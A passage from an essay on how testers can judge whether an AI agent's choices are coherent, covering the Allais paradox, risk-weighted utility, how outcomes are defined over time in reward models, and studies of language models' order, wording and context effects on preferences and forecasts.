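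Someone testing for coherence wants to rule out some behaviour, and so needs something like the economists' version. Schwarz suggests that even for prediction it may be better to keep outcomes fine-grained and restrict the utility function instead. The most developed example of such a restriction concerns attitudes to risk.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Allais described two choices between lotteries. We can picture an urn with 100 numbered balls, from which someone draws one. The prizes are in millions of francs:

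| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C, and Allais thought this reasonable. A guarantees a fortune, so there seems to be little reason to choose B and accept even a small chance of nothing. C and D offer nearly equal chances of winning, but D's prize is five times as large.

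No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. Set u(0) = 0. Choosing A over B implies

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100), so 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500)

Choosing D over C implies

0.10·u(500) > 0.11·u(100)

These contradict each other. The choices also violate the *sure-thing principle*, a close relative of independence. A and B pay the same on balls 12–100, as do C and D, so under this principle those balls shouldn't affect either choice. On the remaining balls, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

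A common defence is that the two zeros on ball 11 are different outcomes. Someone who chose B and drew ball 11 would bitterly regret giving up a certain 100 million. Someone who chose D would probably have won nothing anyway. If we rename B's zero "nothing, with regret" and give it a utility of −2, then u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.2 fit both choices:

A: 1

B: 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.01 × (−2) + 0.89 × 1 = 0.99

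C: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11

D: 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12

With these values for the prizes, the redescription requires the utility of "nothing, with regret" to be below −1. If the same outcome appeared in other lotteries, a tester could check whether the agent avoided it as strongly there, but it appears only once in the Allais choices.

Baccelli and Mongin object that the defence uses regret selectively. A person who chose A and drew ball 5 has missed the 500 million that B would have paid, and should feel some regret too. A person who chose D and drew ball 11 has missed the 100 million that C would have paid, the same loss as with B. If we measure regret ball by ball, as the difference between what the person got and what the other lottery would have paid, the choice between A and B involves the same regrets as the choice between C and D. A person who follows such a measure will choose A and C, or B and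 D, but not Allais's combination of A and D.

Disappointment instead compares a prize with what the same lottery might have paid. B pays 139 million on average and D pays 50 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing with B. Baccelli and Mongin show that a theory of disappointment can produce Allais's choices, but only by violating the sure-thing principle, which the redescription was supposed to protect.

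### Buchak's dilemma and Pettigrew's reply

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps sums of money as outcomes and changes the formula. Buchak (2015), in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends *risk-weighted expected utility*, which adds a function r for the agent's attitude to risk. List a lottery's prizes from worst to best as x₁, x₂ and so on, and write Pₖ for the chance of getting xₖ or better. The value of the lottery is

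u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

The agent starts from the worst prize and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less, so the agent is cautious. With that r and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, the lotteries are worth:

A: 1

B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

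C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The agent chooses A and D, as Allais recommended, and we don't have to redescribe the outcome of winning nothing. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, reply that Buchak's theory properly applies only to fully detailed outcomes, and that it does not easily produce the usual Allais choices when outcomes are described in full detail.

Buchak also argued that redescription faces a dilemma. One option is to make outcomes so specific that each belongs to a single lottery, such as "nothing, from D". Far too many utility functions will then fit the choices. Suppose we want D to have an expected utility of 0.02. We could give "500 from D" a utility of 0.2 and "nothing from D" a utility of 0, or we could give them −8.8 and 1, since 0.10 × (−8.8) + 0.90 × 1 = 0.02. The second assignment implies that the agent would rather win nothing than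 500. If the probabilities are also unknown, we can assume any we like and adjust the utilities to match. Nothing we learn about D helps us predict choices that involve other lotteries.

The other option is to use coarser outcomes, or to restrict the utilities of the fine-grained ones. Buchak argued that any restriction strict enough to solve the first problem would leave no consistent way to assign utilities.

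Richard Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that ordinary expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. He assigns a utility to each pair of a prize and a lottery, but ties these utilities together with a formula. Each prize has a basic utility, which is its utility when the agent gets it for certain. Its utility in a lottery is its basic utility multiplied by the weight that Buchak's rule gives it and divided by its probability. For "500 from B", the basic utility is 2, the weight is 0.10² = 0.01 and the probability is 0.10, so the utility is 2 × 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.2.

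Buchak had found that a similar formula fails when two prizes are equally good. In one example, four prizes with utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6 have probabilities of 30%, 20%, 10% and 40%, and r(p) = p². The 20% prize has a redescribed utility of 6 if we list it before the 10% prize and 5 if we list it after. Neither order is correct, because the two prizes are equally good. Pettigrew's version pools them first, so both get a redescribed utility of 5.5. Buchak accepts that this is consistent and avoids the first horn of the dilemma. For any agent that satisfies Buchak's axioms, the probabilities are unique, and so are the basic utilities apart from their zero point and unit.

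Buchak also objects that utilities should measure how much an agent values its ends, whereas a pair such as "500 from B" mixes an end with a means. In the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Pettigrew replies with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A person may reasonably think a prisoner's death is worse if they shoot the prisoner themselves than if a firing squad does. Pettigrew concludes that people sometimes care about the act as well as its result, and that we can treat risk in the same way.

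Buchak also objects that Pettigrew's utilities don't order the outcomes in any stable way. The lottery B shows the problem. Basic utilities of 0, 1 and 2 should represent the same agent as −1, 0 and 1, since only the zero point has moved. But multiplying them by Pettigrew's factors gives different rankings:

| Prize from B | Multiplier | Basic utility | Redescribed utility | Basic utility, shifted | Redescribed utility, shifted |
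|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.99 |
| 100 million | 1.09 | 1 | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 million | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |

Winning 100 million from B is better than winning 500 million from B on the original scale, but worse on the shifted scale. Both scales lead to the same choices between lotteries, so a tester can't tell from the choices which ranking is right. This doesn't matter if the tester only wants to predict which lottery an AI will choose, but a tester who wants to learn which results the AI would like to bring about would do better with Buchak's separate functions for utility and risk.

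Buchak's and Pettigrew's theories allow exactly the same choices, so no coherence test can decide between them. Both are also harder to refute than ordinary expected utility over sums of money. Of the four ways to answer Allais's two questions, ordinary expected utility allows only A with C and B with D. Buchak's theory also allows A with D, and it allows B with C if, for example, r(p) = √p and the prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.03. A tester who gives an AI only these two choices therefore can't catch it violating either theory. The tester would first have to estimate r and u from the AI's choices between other lotteries, and then check whether those estimates predict its answers to Allais's questions.

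## Should an outcome be a moment, a whole history or something between?

Each of Allais's questions is about a single draw from an urn. An agent that keeps acting passes through many situations, so anyone testing it also has to decide how much time one outcome covers. The AI researcher Richard Ngo compared two answers in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't settle the matter. They concern an agent's preferences at one moment, between outcomes of which only one can happen. Once it has happened, the axioms put no limit on what the agent prefers next. Ngo therefore needed a further definition of coherence for behaviour over time, and considered two:

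- Snapshots: an outcome is the state of the world at one instant. Behaviour is coherent if we can give every state a fixed value such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total, counting the next state and everything that follows from it if the agent goes on choosing well.
- Whole histories: an outcome is one way for the universe to play out from beginning to end. Behaviour is coherent if some utility function over these histories fits it, and as Shah's construction showed, one always does.

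Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go from there to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories, the agent may simply like travelling in a circle enough to pay $150 for it. If outcomes are snapshots that record only the town, the agent has paid $150 to reach a state it was already in. If it could have stayed put, no fixed values for the towns can explain that choice. If it had to leave town every day, the circle might have been its best route.

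Ngo points out that no coherence theorem gives a reason to define outcomes as snapshots rather than histories. Calling the round trip incoherent therefore requires a separate argument for snapshots, and Ngo knew of no compelling one.

### Three difficulties with snapshots

One difficulty is that an agent's utility function may change. People sometimes choose to want different things, and blackmail or brain damage can also change what they want. Ngo expects this to matter little for a very capable AI, because the better an agent is at getting what it wants, the more it loses by coming to want something else. That assumes the agent can protect its utility function. A language model can't do this if its developer retrains it between two tests, so a tester should at least check that both tests used the same version.

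Ngo thinks a more important problem is that snapshots rule out some reasonable goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. No single state of the world shows whether this has happened, because the records of earlier years may be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be content to play only the last note and falsely believe they had played the rest. Ngo thinks almost everyone cares to some extent about how things come about. The goals of some proposed AI systems would also depend on this. For example, Eric Drexler's AI services must finish within a set time and use limited resources.

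One objection is that if the laws of physics are reversible, the present state of the universe contains traces of everything that has happened, including who read the book. Ngo replies that our expectations about AI shouldn't depend on such fine details of physics. And if a snapshot contained the whole past, defining outcomes as snapshots would be as permissive as defining them as histories.

The last difficulty is that no state ever recurs exactly. After the round trip the agent is older and remembers the journey, so it is in a new state F′, not the original F, and we can't call it incoherent even under the snapshot definition. In everyday life we ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, although only the second offer leads to having both an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. But an agent could care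 a great deal about that memory without violating any theorem.

Ngo concludes that the claim "capable agents will appear coherent" has content only if we sort outcomes by the features humans find important, and that the standard theorems then no longer support the claim. Ngo would rather ask whether an AI is goal-directed, and admit that the answer is partly subjective. In a later note at the top of the essay, Ngo stands by the broad conclusion but is no longer confident that the two definitions are useful.

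A tester can state the relevant features in advance, but still needs to know what a given choice of features rules out.

### Three towns

We can find out exactly using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The three towns lie on a circle. Each day the agent collects a reward that depends only on the town it is in, then either stays for free or pays c to move to the next town. A reward t days ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one today, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

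Let M be the highest of the three rewards. An agent that stays for ever in the town that pays M gets

M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1 − γ)

An agent that starts in that town and always moves on collects at most M a day and pays c every day, so it gets at most

(M − c)/(1 − γ)

Staying in the best town is better than circling by at least c/(1 − γ). An agent that starts elsewhere reaches the best town within two days and would do better to stop there. So if moving has any cost, "always move on" is not optimal for any choice of the three rewards. For example, let the rewards be 2 in San Francisco, 3 in San Jose and 4 in Berkeley, with c = 1 and γ = 0.9. Staying in Berkeley is worth 40, and circling from there is worth about 20.4.

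The agent can follow eight fixed rules, since it can stay or move on in each of three towns. Town-based rewards exclude only "always move on". Each of the other seven rules has the agent stay in at least one town, and the rule is optimal if every town where the agent stays has a high enough reward and the other towns have none.

Suppose the reward can also depend on the journey, and the agent receives c + 1 for every move and nothing for staying. Each move brings a net gain of 1, so "always move on" is worth 1/(1 − γ), and any day of rest lowers the total. This makes the eighth rule optimal, so the test no longer excludes any of the rules. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general recipe: a reward of 0 for the action that the rule prescribes in the current state, and −1 for any other. This is Shah's construction with states in place of histories. It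 still can't make an agent's behaviour uniquely optimal if the agent stays in San Jose on one visit and moves on at the next.

A tester who allows rewards for journeys can still rule out some behavior by changing the fare. Suppose an agent always moves on when the fare is $200 and always stays when it is $50. If circling is optimal at $200, it must also be optimal at $50, because an agent that travels every day saves the most when the fare falls. So if a dollar of fare always counts as a dollar lost, no reward for towns and journeys fits this agent.

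### What a reward for the latest step can't express

A *Markov* reward depends only on the latest step, meaning the current state, the action and perhaps the state it leads to. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each definition, they proved that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

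One of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do. Suppose a Markov reward makes always going clockwise and always going anticlockwise both optimal on our circle. Then both directions are optimal in every town, so shuttling between San Francisco and San Jose is optimal too. No Markov reward can therefore make only the two steady journeys optimal.

The problem remains if the acceptable options only have to beat the unacceptable ones, without being equally good. Suppose an agent enters two rooms in turn and presses a red or a blue button in each, and the task is to press different colours. Write x for the reward in the first room and y for the discounted reward in the second. Then

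(x_red + y_blue) + (x_blue + y_red) = (x_red + y_red) + (x_blue + y_blue)

The two acceptable histories have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both beat both of them.

Abel and colleagues also looked at how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, in batches of 200, for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

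These results are of limited use to a tester who only observes an agent's behavior. The agent follows one policy, and Skalse and Abate's recipe works for any single policy that maps states to actions. The theorem rules anything out only if the tester also learns how the agent ranks policies or histories it did not choose, for instance by asking it.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found the exact condition that a ranking must meet. They start from an agent whose preferences between lotteries over finite histories satisfy the four axioms. A suitable reward then always exists: at each step, pay the agent the amount by which that step changes the utility of its history so far. But calculating this payment may require the whole history. For the reward to be Markov, with a discount that may differ from step to step, the preferences must satisfy one further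 axiom. If t is a step and A and B are two possible continuations, then

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step may shrink the agent's preference between two continuations, or erase it, but may not reverse it. The button task breaks this rule, because the agent should prefer blue to red after pressing red, and red to blue after pressing blue.

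Ngo's thousand-year book satisfies the rule. Let γ be 1 for each year when someone reads the book and 0 for any other year, and give a reward of 1 if someone reads it in the thousandth year. The total is 1 if the book had a reader every year, and 0 otherwise. So a goal can concern a whole history even if its rewards depend only on the latest step, provided that each step includes the year and whether anyone read the book.

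Skalse and Abate describe three families of goals that Markov rewards mostly can't express. The first combines several rewards in some way other than a weighted sum, such as making the smaller of two totals as large as possible. The second is caution about the total reward, such as preferring a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The third concerns what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer can express that goal by listing the states from which return is possible, but no single reward expresses it in every environment.

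Researchers have proposed richer ways to specify goals, but the more goals a tester can express, the less behavior a coherence test can rule out. Shuwa Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several components can capture any set of deterministic policies. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list ten alternatives to the ordinary Markov reward and rate eight as more expressive.

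### Grouping histories

A tester can also choose something between the current town and the entire past by grouping histories into classes and counting each class as one outcome. Suppose each class is defined by the current town and the list of towns the agent has visited. An agent that wants to see all three towns can now pass the test by making two moves and stopping. Endless circling still fails, because the list of visited towns stops growing once it contains all three, and the earlier argument then applies to the rest of the journey. This grouping excludes goals that depend on the order of the visits or the number of laps.

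Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the classes from the agent's preferences. Two histories belong to the same class if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any further step common to both. Haskell proves that these classes give the smallest record of the past that lets us evaluate the agent's plans step by step. For someone whose enjoyment of a good depends on habit, for example, the record might be a running measure of past consumption.

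The method excludes agents that are not *dynamically consistent*. An agent is dynamically consistent if it already prefers one plan to another today whenever it will prefer that plan tomorrow regardless of what happens in the meantime. A traveller is not dynamically consistent if they plan today to spend the weekend in San Jose, but tomorrow will want to leave regardless of what happens before then.

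A tester would have trouble using Haskell's classes. They depend on how the agent compares two different pasts, and nobody can offer it a choice between pasts, so these comparisons are non-practical preferences in Dreier's sense. The classes also adapt to the agent's preferences, which brings back Filipović's problem of double evaluation. If the agent values every extra lap, each number of laps gets its own class, and the agent passes the test even if it circles endlessly.

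### Limited memory

Another option is to limit how much of the past can affect the reward. A *reward machine* has a finite number of internal settings. Events switch it from one setting to another, and the reward depends on both the setting and the latest event. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a mining agent earns 1 if it collected gold earlier and 1.1 if it collected platinum. The machine's setting only has to record which metal the agent collected. If we count that setting as part of the state, the reward is Markov again.

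Finite memory rules out goals that require unlimited counting, as Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) note in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*. For example, an agent might want to make exactly as many clockwise trips as anticlockwise ones, with no limit on the number of trips. No finite machine can always track the difference. The book needs a count only up to a thousand, so a machine with about a thousand settings is enough.

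A small memory can still allow the paid circle. If the machine remembers only yesterday's town, it can give a large reward whenever today's town is different, which makes "always move on" optimal again. A record of all the towns visited so far takes more memory but rules out endless circling. So the tester has to specify what the memory holds as well as its size.

### A fixed date or a time horizon

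A tester can also assume that the agent cares only about the state of the world on one date, such as its town and its bank balance at midnight on 31 December. An agent that circles until then ends up in a town it could have reached with at most two moves. If it circled for more than two days, it has less money than it could have had in that town, so no utility function that favours more money fits its behaviour.

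Comparing two ways the same midnight could turn out partly answers Ngo's objection that states never recur, because nothing has to happen twice. But the agent that circled remembers the trip, and the tester must still decide to ignore those memories.

Defining an outcome as the state of the world at a fixed date excludes every goal about what happens on the way, including Ngo's book and song, a promise kept in June, and an enjoyable journey. Some theorists expect training to favour preferences about later outcomes, and this outcome space would best suit systems with such preferences. The tester also needs to choose the right date, because money that an agent spends in December may be an investment that pays off in March.

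With a *time horizon*, only what happens up to a stated day counts. Suppose the next town is worth $20 a day more to the agent than the present one, and the fare is $50. If the agent would have three days there before the horizon, moving gains it $60, so it should pay the fare. If it would have only two, moving gains it $40, so it should stay. The agent may therefore move on Monday but refuse on Tuesday, and a tester who forgot the horizon would mistake this for a preference reversal.

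If rewards depend only on the town, a horizon still excludes "always move on", because paying a fare on the last day gains the agent nothing. A horizon also excludes any goal whose results come after it ends. A ten-year horizon would exclude a thousand-year book, but it would suit a service that has to finish its job by Friday. Within the horizon, the tester can still let the agent's preferences depend on whole histories. Abel and colleagues give the example of reaching a goal safely in under thirty steps, or else a subgoal in under twenty.

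### The same payoff at two dates

All these outcome spaces, except whole histories and a single fixed date, require the tester to treat something at one time as the same as something at another. Tests of whether predictions are consistent over time require this too. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) call a model coherent if its present prediction equals the average of its expected predictions after seeing new data.

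Suppose that on Friday a model gives a 60% chance of rain on Sunday. It also expects that Saturday's data will move its forecast to 80% or 20%, with equal probability. The average of those is 50%, so the model is incoherent. A bookmaker can exploit an agent that trades at the model's prices, using a contract that pays $1 if it rains on Sunday:

1. On Friday, the bookmaker sells the agent the contract for 60 cents.
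2. Also on Friday, the bookmaker pays the agent 50 cents for a promise to hand over, on Saturday, whatever the contract is then worth.
3. On Saturday, the agent hands over that amount, either 80 or 20 cents. The bookmaker pays the same amount back to the agent for a second contract, under which the agent owes $1 if it rains on Sunday.

Saturday's payments cancel. If it rains on Sunday, the agent receives $1 and owes $1, and if it stays dry, no money is due. Either way, the agent has lost 10 cents. Reason and colleagues prove that if the agent must always be able to cover its possible debts, its largest certain loss is D/(1 + D) of its wealth, where D measures the gap between the two predictions. Here D is 0.1, so the loss is at most about 9%.

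The trades work only because both contracts pay out on the same event. If the first paid out on rain in Oxford and the second on rain in Cambridge, Sunday's payments might not cancel, and the prices of 60 and 50 cents would not conflict. The definition also applies to only one target, one history and one kind of new data at a time, so a model can be coherent about Sunday's rain but incoherent about Monday's.

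A model can predict accurately without being consistent in this way. Reason and colleagues tested many models on eight datasets. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, made the best predictions on seven of them. But on all five datasets that involved sorting items into categories, TabPFN was at least about ten times as incoherent, by their measure, as a generally less accurate method.

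Treating the two payoffs as the same is easy to justify with forecasts, because Sunday's weather settles both contracts and anyone can check it. No such event links a stay in San Francisco on Monday with a stay there on Thursday, so the tester has to assume the two stays are equivalent.

A forecast that rises from 50% to 80% after new data is not a fault if the model's earlier probabilities allowed for equally large falls in other cases. New information can also explain a round trip, as it explained the refusal in Sen's tea example. A traveller who pays to visit San Jose, finds the museum shut and pays to come home may have had the same values throughout.

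## When does a change of context make a different outcome?

The traveller who finds the museum shut has learned something between one choice and the next. An AI's choices can also differ when it has learned nothing new about the options, because someone else is asking, or because the tester has changed the wording or the assigned role. A tester can model such differences in two ways:

- With one utility function for every context, written u(o), an outcome o has the same value whatever the circumstances of the choice.
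- With a utility function that may vary with the context, written u(o, c), the same outcome may be worth more in one context c than in another.

Suppose an assistant can give any reader a terse or a thorough answer. It gives programmers terse answers and school pupils thorough ones. If the only outcomes are "terse answer" and "thorough answer", its choices imply

u(terse) > u(thorough), from the programmers

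u(thorough) > u(terse), from the pupils

No function u(o) satisfies both lines, so the assistant has reversed its preference. If the value may depend on the reader, the same choices imply

u(terse, programmer) > u(thorough, programmer)

u(thorough, pupil) > u(terse, pupil)

We now have four unknowns, and the values 1, 0, 1 and 0 fit. The algebra is the same whether we call the reader a context or make the reader part of the outcome, as in "terse answer for a programmer".

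Most people would accept this split, since pupils and programmers need different things. But u(o, c) would also fit an assistant that gave shorter answers on Tuesdays. It can't fit a cycle within one context, such as preferring short answers to medium ones, medium to long and long to short for the same programmer. If there are only two lengths and the assistant chooses consistently within each context, u(o, c) fits any pattern of choices.

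### Choices that span contexts

A tester can get more out of u(o, c) by offering choices that involve both readers. Suppose a pupil and a programmer are waiting, and the assistant has time for one thorough answer and one terse one. Which of them gets the longer answer? Assume that the value of serving both is the sum of the values of serving each. Under u(o), the total is u(thorough) + u(terse) either way, so the assistant should be indifferent. For u(o, c), write

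a = u(thorough, pupil) − u(terse, pupil)

b = u(terse, programmer) − u(thorough, programmer)

The earlier choices showed that a and b are positive. Giving the longer answer to the pupil is better by a + b, so an assistant that gives it to the programmer fails the test even though its values may depend on the reader.

Choices within one context can't show whether a is larger than b. Even choices between lotteries fix u(o, c) only up to a zero point and a unit for each context, so a pupil's gain of 3 and a programmer's gain of 1 aren't yet on the same scale. To compare them, the tester can ask for a single page that everyone will read. Suppose the assistant writes a terse page for one pupil and one programmer, but a thorough page when a second programmer joins them. If both programmers count equally, the first choice implies b > a and the second implies a > 2b. Together they imply a > 2a, which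 is impossible for a positive number.

Economists have an exact version of this test. Andrews points to a result by Echenique and Saito about agents that divide a budget between possible states of the world, such as rain and drought. The agent may value money differently in each state, yet a finite set of its choices can still show that no such utility function fits. The same reasoning applies when an assistant divides a budget between readers. Suppose that on Monday the assistant has 100 credits, words cost one credit each, and it buys 50 words for each reader. On Tuesday it has 200 credits, and the pupil's words cost two credits each while the programmer's still cost one. It buys 80 words for the pupil and 40 for the programmer.

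Monday's purchase implies that one more word was worth the same for either reader. On Tuesday the pupil gets more words than on Monday and the programmer gets fewer. If each extra word to a reader is worth no more than the last, one more word for the pupil is now worth at most as much as one for the programmer. But the assistant is paying twice the price for it, so no utility function fits both purchases, however differently the assistant values the two readers.

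All these tests assume that the readers' values can be added together. An assistant that cares about whose turn it is might reasonably violate that assumption. The tester also must not count "both readers are waiting" as a third context with its own values, since that would make every cross-context choice uninformative.

### One agent or several motives?

The assistant might have one set of goals that includes giving each reader a suitable answer. Or it might have two motives, one active in conversations about code and the other in conversations about homework. Either would produce terse answers for programmers and thorough ones for pupils, so we can't tell from the original choices which is true.

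A tester can change the conversation in which the assistant decides while keeping the readers fixed. For example, the tester could ask for one page for the same pupil and the same programmer, once at the end of a coding session and once at the end of a homework session. If the assistant writes a terse page (b) the first time and a thorough one (a) the second, its choices imply b > a and then a > b. Making the readers part of the outcome doesn't remove the contradiction, because they are the same both times. A utility function would fit these choices only if its value also depended on the preceding conversation.

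Repeated reversals across many such pairs would be good evidence of persistently contextual motives, provided the two sessions gave the assistant the same information. Even a unified agent might well change its mind if the programmer had complained about long pages during the coding session. Passing the test would be weaker evidence of unity, since Udell's perfectly bargaining shards would pass too.

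### Which changes should count?

To use either model, a tester has to decide which changes of context can make a different outcome. The tester can reasonably start by asking whether the change affects what happens to anyone, or what the agent has reason to believe.

| Change of context | Starting assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options, labels, paraphrase | Same outcome | The result of each option stays the same |
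| Who is affected | Possibly a different outcome | The result happens to someone else |
| What the agent knows | Same outcome, perhaps a new probability | Evidence changes what the agent should expect |
| Assigned role, language, earlier conversation | Disputed | The change may carry instructions or evidence, or may only trigger a habit |

The first row seems the safest. An option's position on a list is hardly what Broome calls a justifier. An agent could care about it, but a tester who allowed for that would again have to label every option with its menu.

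Much recent work on context has tested probabilities rather than preferences. Testers face a similar problem there, because they have to decide when two questions are about the same event, as with the two rain contracts.

### Order, labels and wording

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a model sees two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a measure of risk, and replies with the letter A or B. The researchers hold the prompt fixed and group together the replies that name the same alternative. If A and B describe identical portfolios, the two letters should be equally likely. The score is

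1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

which is 1 if the letters are equally likely and 0 if the model always gives the same one. Across twelve models, scores ranged from 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, down to 0.000. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.009, which means that one letter took over 99% of its answers to an average pair.

An agent with a utility function could break ties between identical portfolios by always taking the first, and it would lose nothing. Taking the first of two different portfolios is a more serious problem, because the model then chooses X over Y in one order and Y over X in the other. A utility function over portfolios can fit those choices only if the model is indifferent between X and Y. The researchers checked for this in seven models by showing each pair in both orders. The models never chose by position when one portfolio was better on both return and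 risk. They did so in 14% of pairs where one portfolio offered more return but also more risk, and in 42% of pairs that a fitted utility function rated as equal. Position therefore worked mostly as a tie-breaker, although 14% is a large share of pairs to count as ties.

For most of their other tests, the researchers subtract the effect of position. Suppose the model's internal score for portfolio X is d higher than its score for Y, and being listed first adds a bonus of s. The first option's score minus the second's is then s + d when X comes first and s − d when Y does. Half the difference between these two values is d, so the bonus cancels out. A model can therefore do well on the paper's transitivity test even if its raw answers depend on the order of the options.

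The researchers also reworded the question while leaving the portfolios unchanged. They summarised each model's attitude to risk with one number, β, by fitting the formula

value = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.0091 with the original wording and 0.00015 with a compact layout. Take a safe portfolio with μ = 6 and σ = 10, and a risky one with μ = 10 and σ = 40. The original wording gives them values of about 4.8 and −5.5, so the model should choose the safe one. The compact layout gives about 6.0 and 9.7, so it should choose the risky one. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model from Google, was much steadier, with β between 0.0044 and 0.0050 for all three wordings.

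Andrews would count such reversals as failures. He advises writing the formal problem first, generating several descriptions of it, and including the answers to all of them in the test.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ask whether a model assigns probabilities to events or to descriptions of events. They wrote ten pairs of questions about future events, with each pair meant to describe one event in two ways, and put them to three models. In separate chats, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 and a 10% chance of the death toll reaching four figures. A trader could buy a one-dollar contract from the model at 3 cents, sell it back under the other description at 10, and keep 7 cents whatever happened. Gemma 4 31B gave the first description 20% and the second 10%, so the second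 wording doesn't sound more likely to every model.

Some pairs were less well matched. In one, the first question was whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the second was whether they would "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so blocking could reasonably get the higher probability. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model from Alibaba, gave 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down. Gemini gave 30% and 35%, and Gemma gave 60% and 70%. If striking down a rule also blocks it, Gemini and Gemma were inconsistent even when the two are treated as different outcomes.

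Filbry and colleagues count any difference between the two answers, however small, as a violation. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model might sometimes have given different numbers for the same question. Asking each wording several times would separate the effect of the description from that noise.

### Irrelevant details and relevant news

A tester can also add context without changing the question. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, collected 365,100 forecasts about share prices from fifteen models. In the basic test, a model sees a share's last 60 daily returns and estimates the chance that the next daily return will fall in a given range. Four basic ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "range 1 or range 2". The model answers each question in a separate session.

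The researchers then calculate the largest profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to the return falling in each of two neighbouring ranges, a total of 78.33%, but gave 81.67% to it falling in either. A trader who stakes a third of a dollar on each range and a third against the combination makes about 1.1 cents whatever happens.

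GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did best, with the trader's guaranteed profit against it averaging about a fifth of a cent. Andrews and Sarkar then gave it one of seven short notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the notes made its forecasts significantly less coherent, and irrelevant details could raise the trader's profit about tenfold. Randomness is unlikely to explain much of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs of the basic test.

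These would still be failures if the probabilities could depend on context, because the tester attached the same note to all 14 questions and compared only those answers with one another. A model might reasonably give one set of forecasts for coffee drinkers and another for everyone else, but each set should still be coherent.

The note in which the person says their gut puts the probability at around 70% is harder to judge. It is weak evidence for a rise when attached to a question about a rise, and weak evidence against one when attached to a question about no rise. Since each session is separate, a model that treated the note as evidence both times would have received different evidence each time. This note was among those with the largest effects, so the tenfold figure may partly reflect a change in what the model had been told. Such a change can't explain the effect of the note about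 coffee, which also raised incoherence significantly.

A model can change its forecast after reading a headline about the company without being incoherent. A tester can still check whether the forecasts made with the headline are coherent with one another. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding the company's name and a real headline made the forecasts much less coherent.

### Assigned roles

Andrews advises testers to keep one role for each batch of questions, because the axioms apply to choices that we attribute to a single decision-maker. This makes the role part of c, so the tester compares only choices with the same c.

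The case for Andrews's rule is good when the role specifies whose goals the model should serve. A model acting for a cautious pensioner should choose different investments from one acting for a gambler, and the investments affect different people. The case is weaker when the role is only a job title. Whether it rains in Boston tomorrow doesn't depend on whether the model is playing a forecaster or a farmer, so two different probabilities would need explaining. The model may have taken the role as a request to imitate a farmer's opinion rather than to predict the weather. The tester can remove that ambiguity by asking for the model's best estimate in both roles.

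Fixing a role may affect the result. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen, which found that personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models' choices substantially less consistent with utility maximisation. A tester who follows the advice should therefore repeat the test with several roles and with none. Even passing in every tested role would not show how the model will behave in an untested one, and users can assign any role.

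### Language and style

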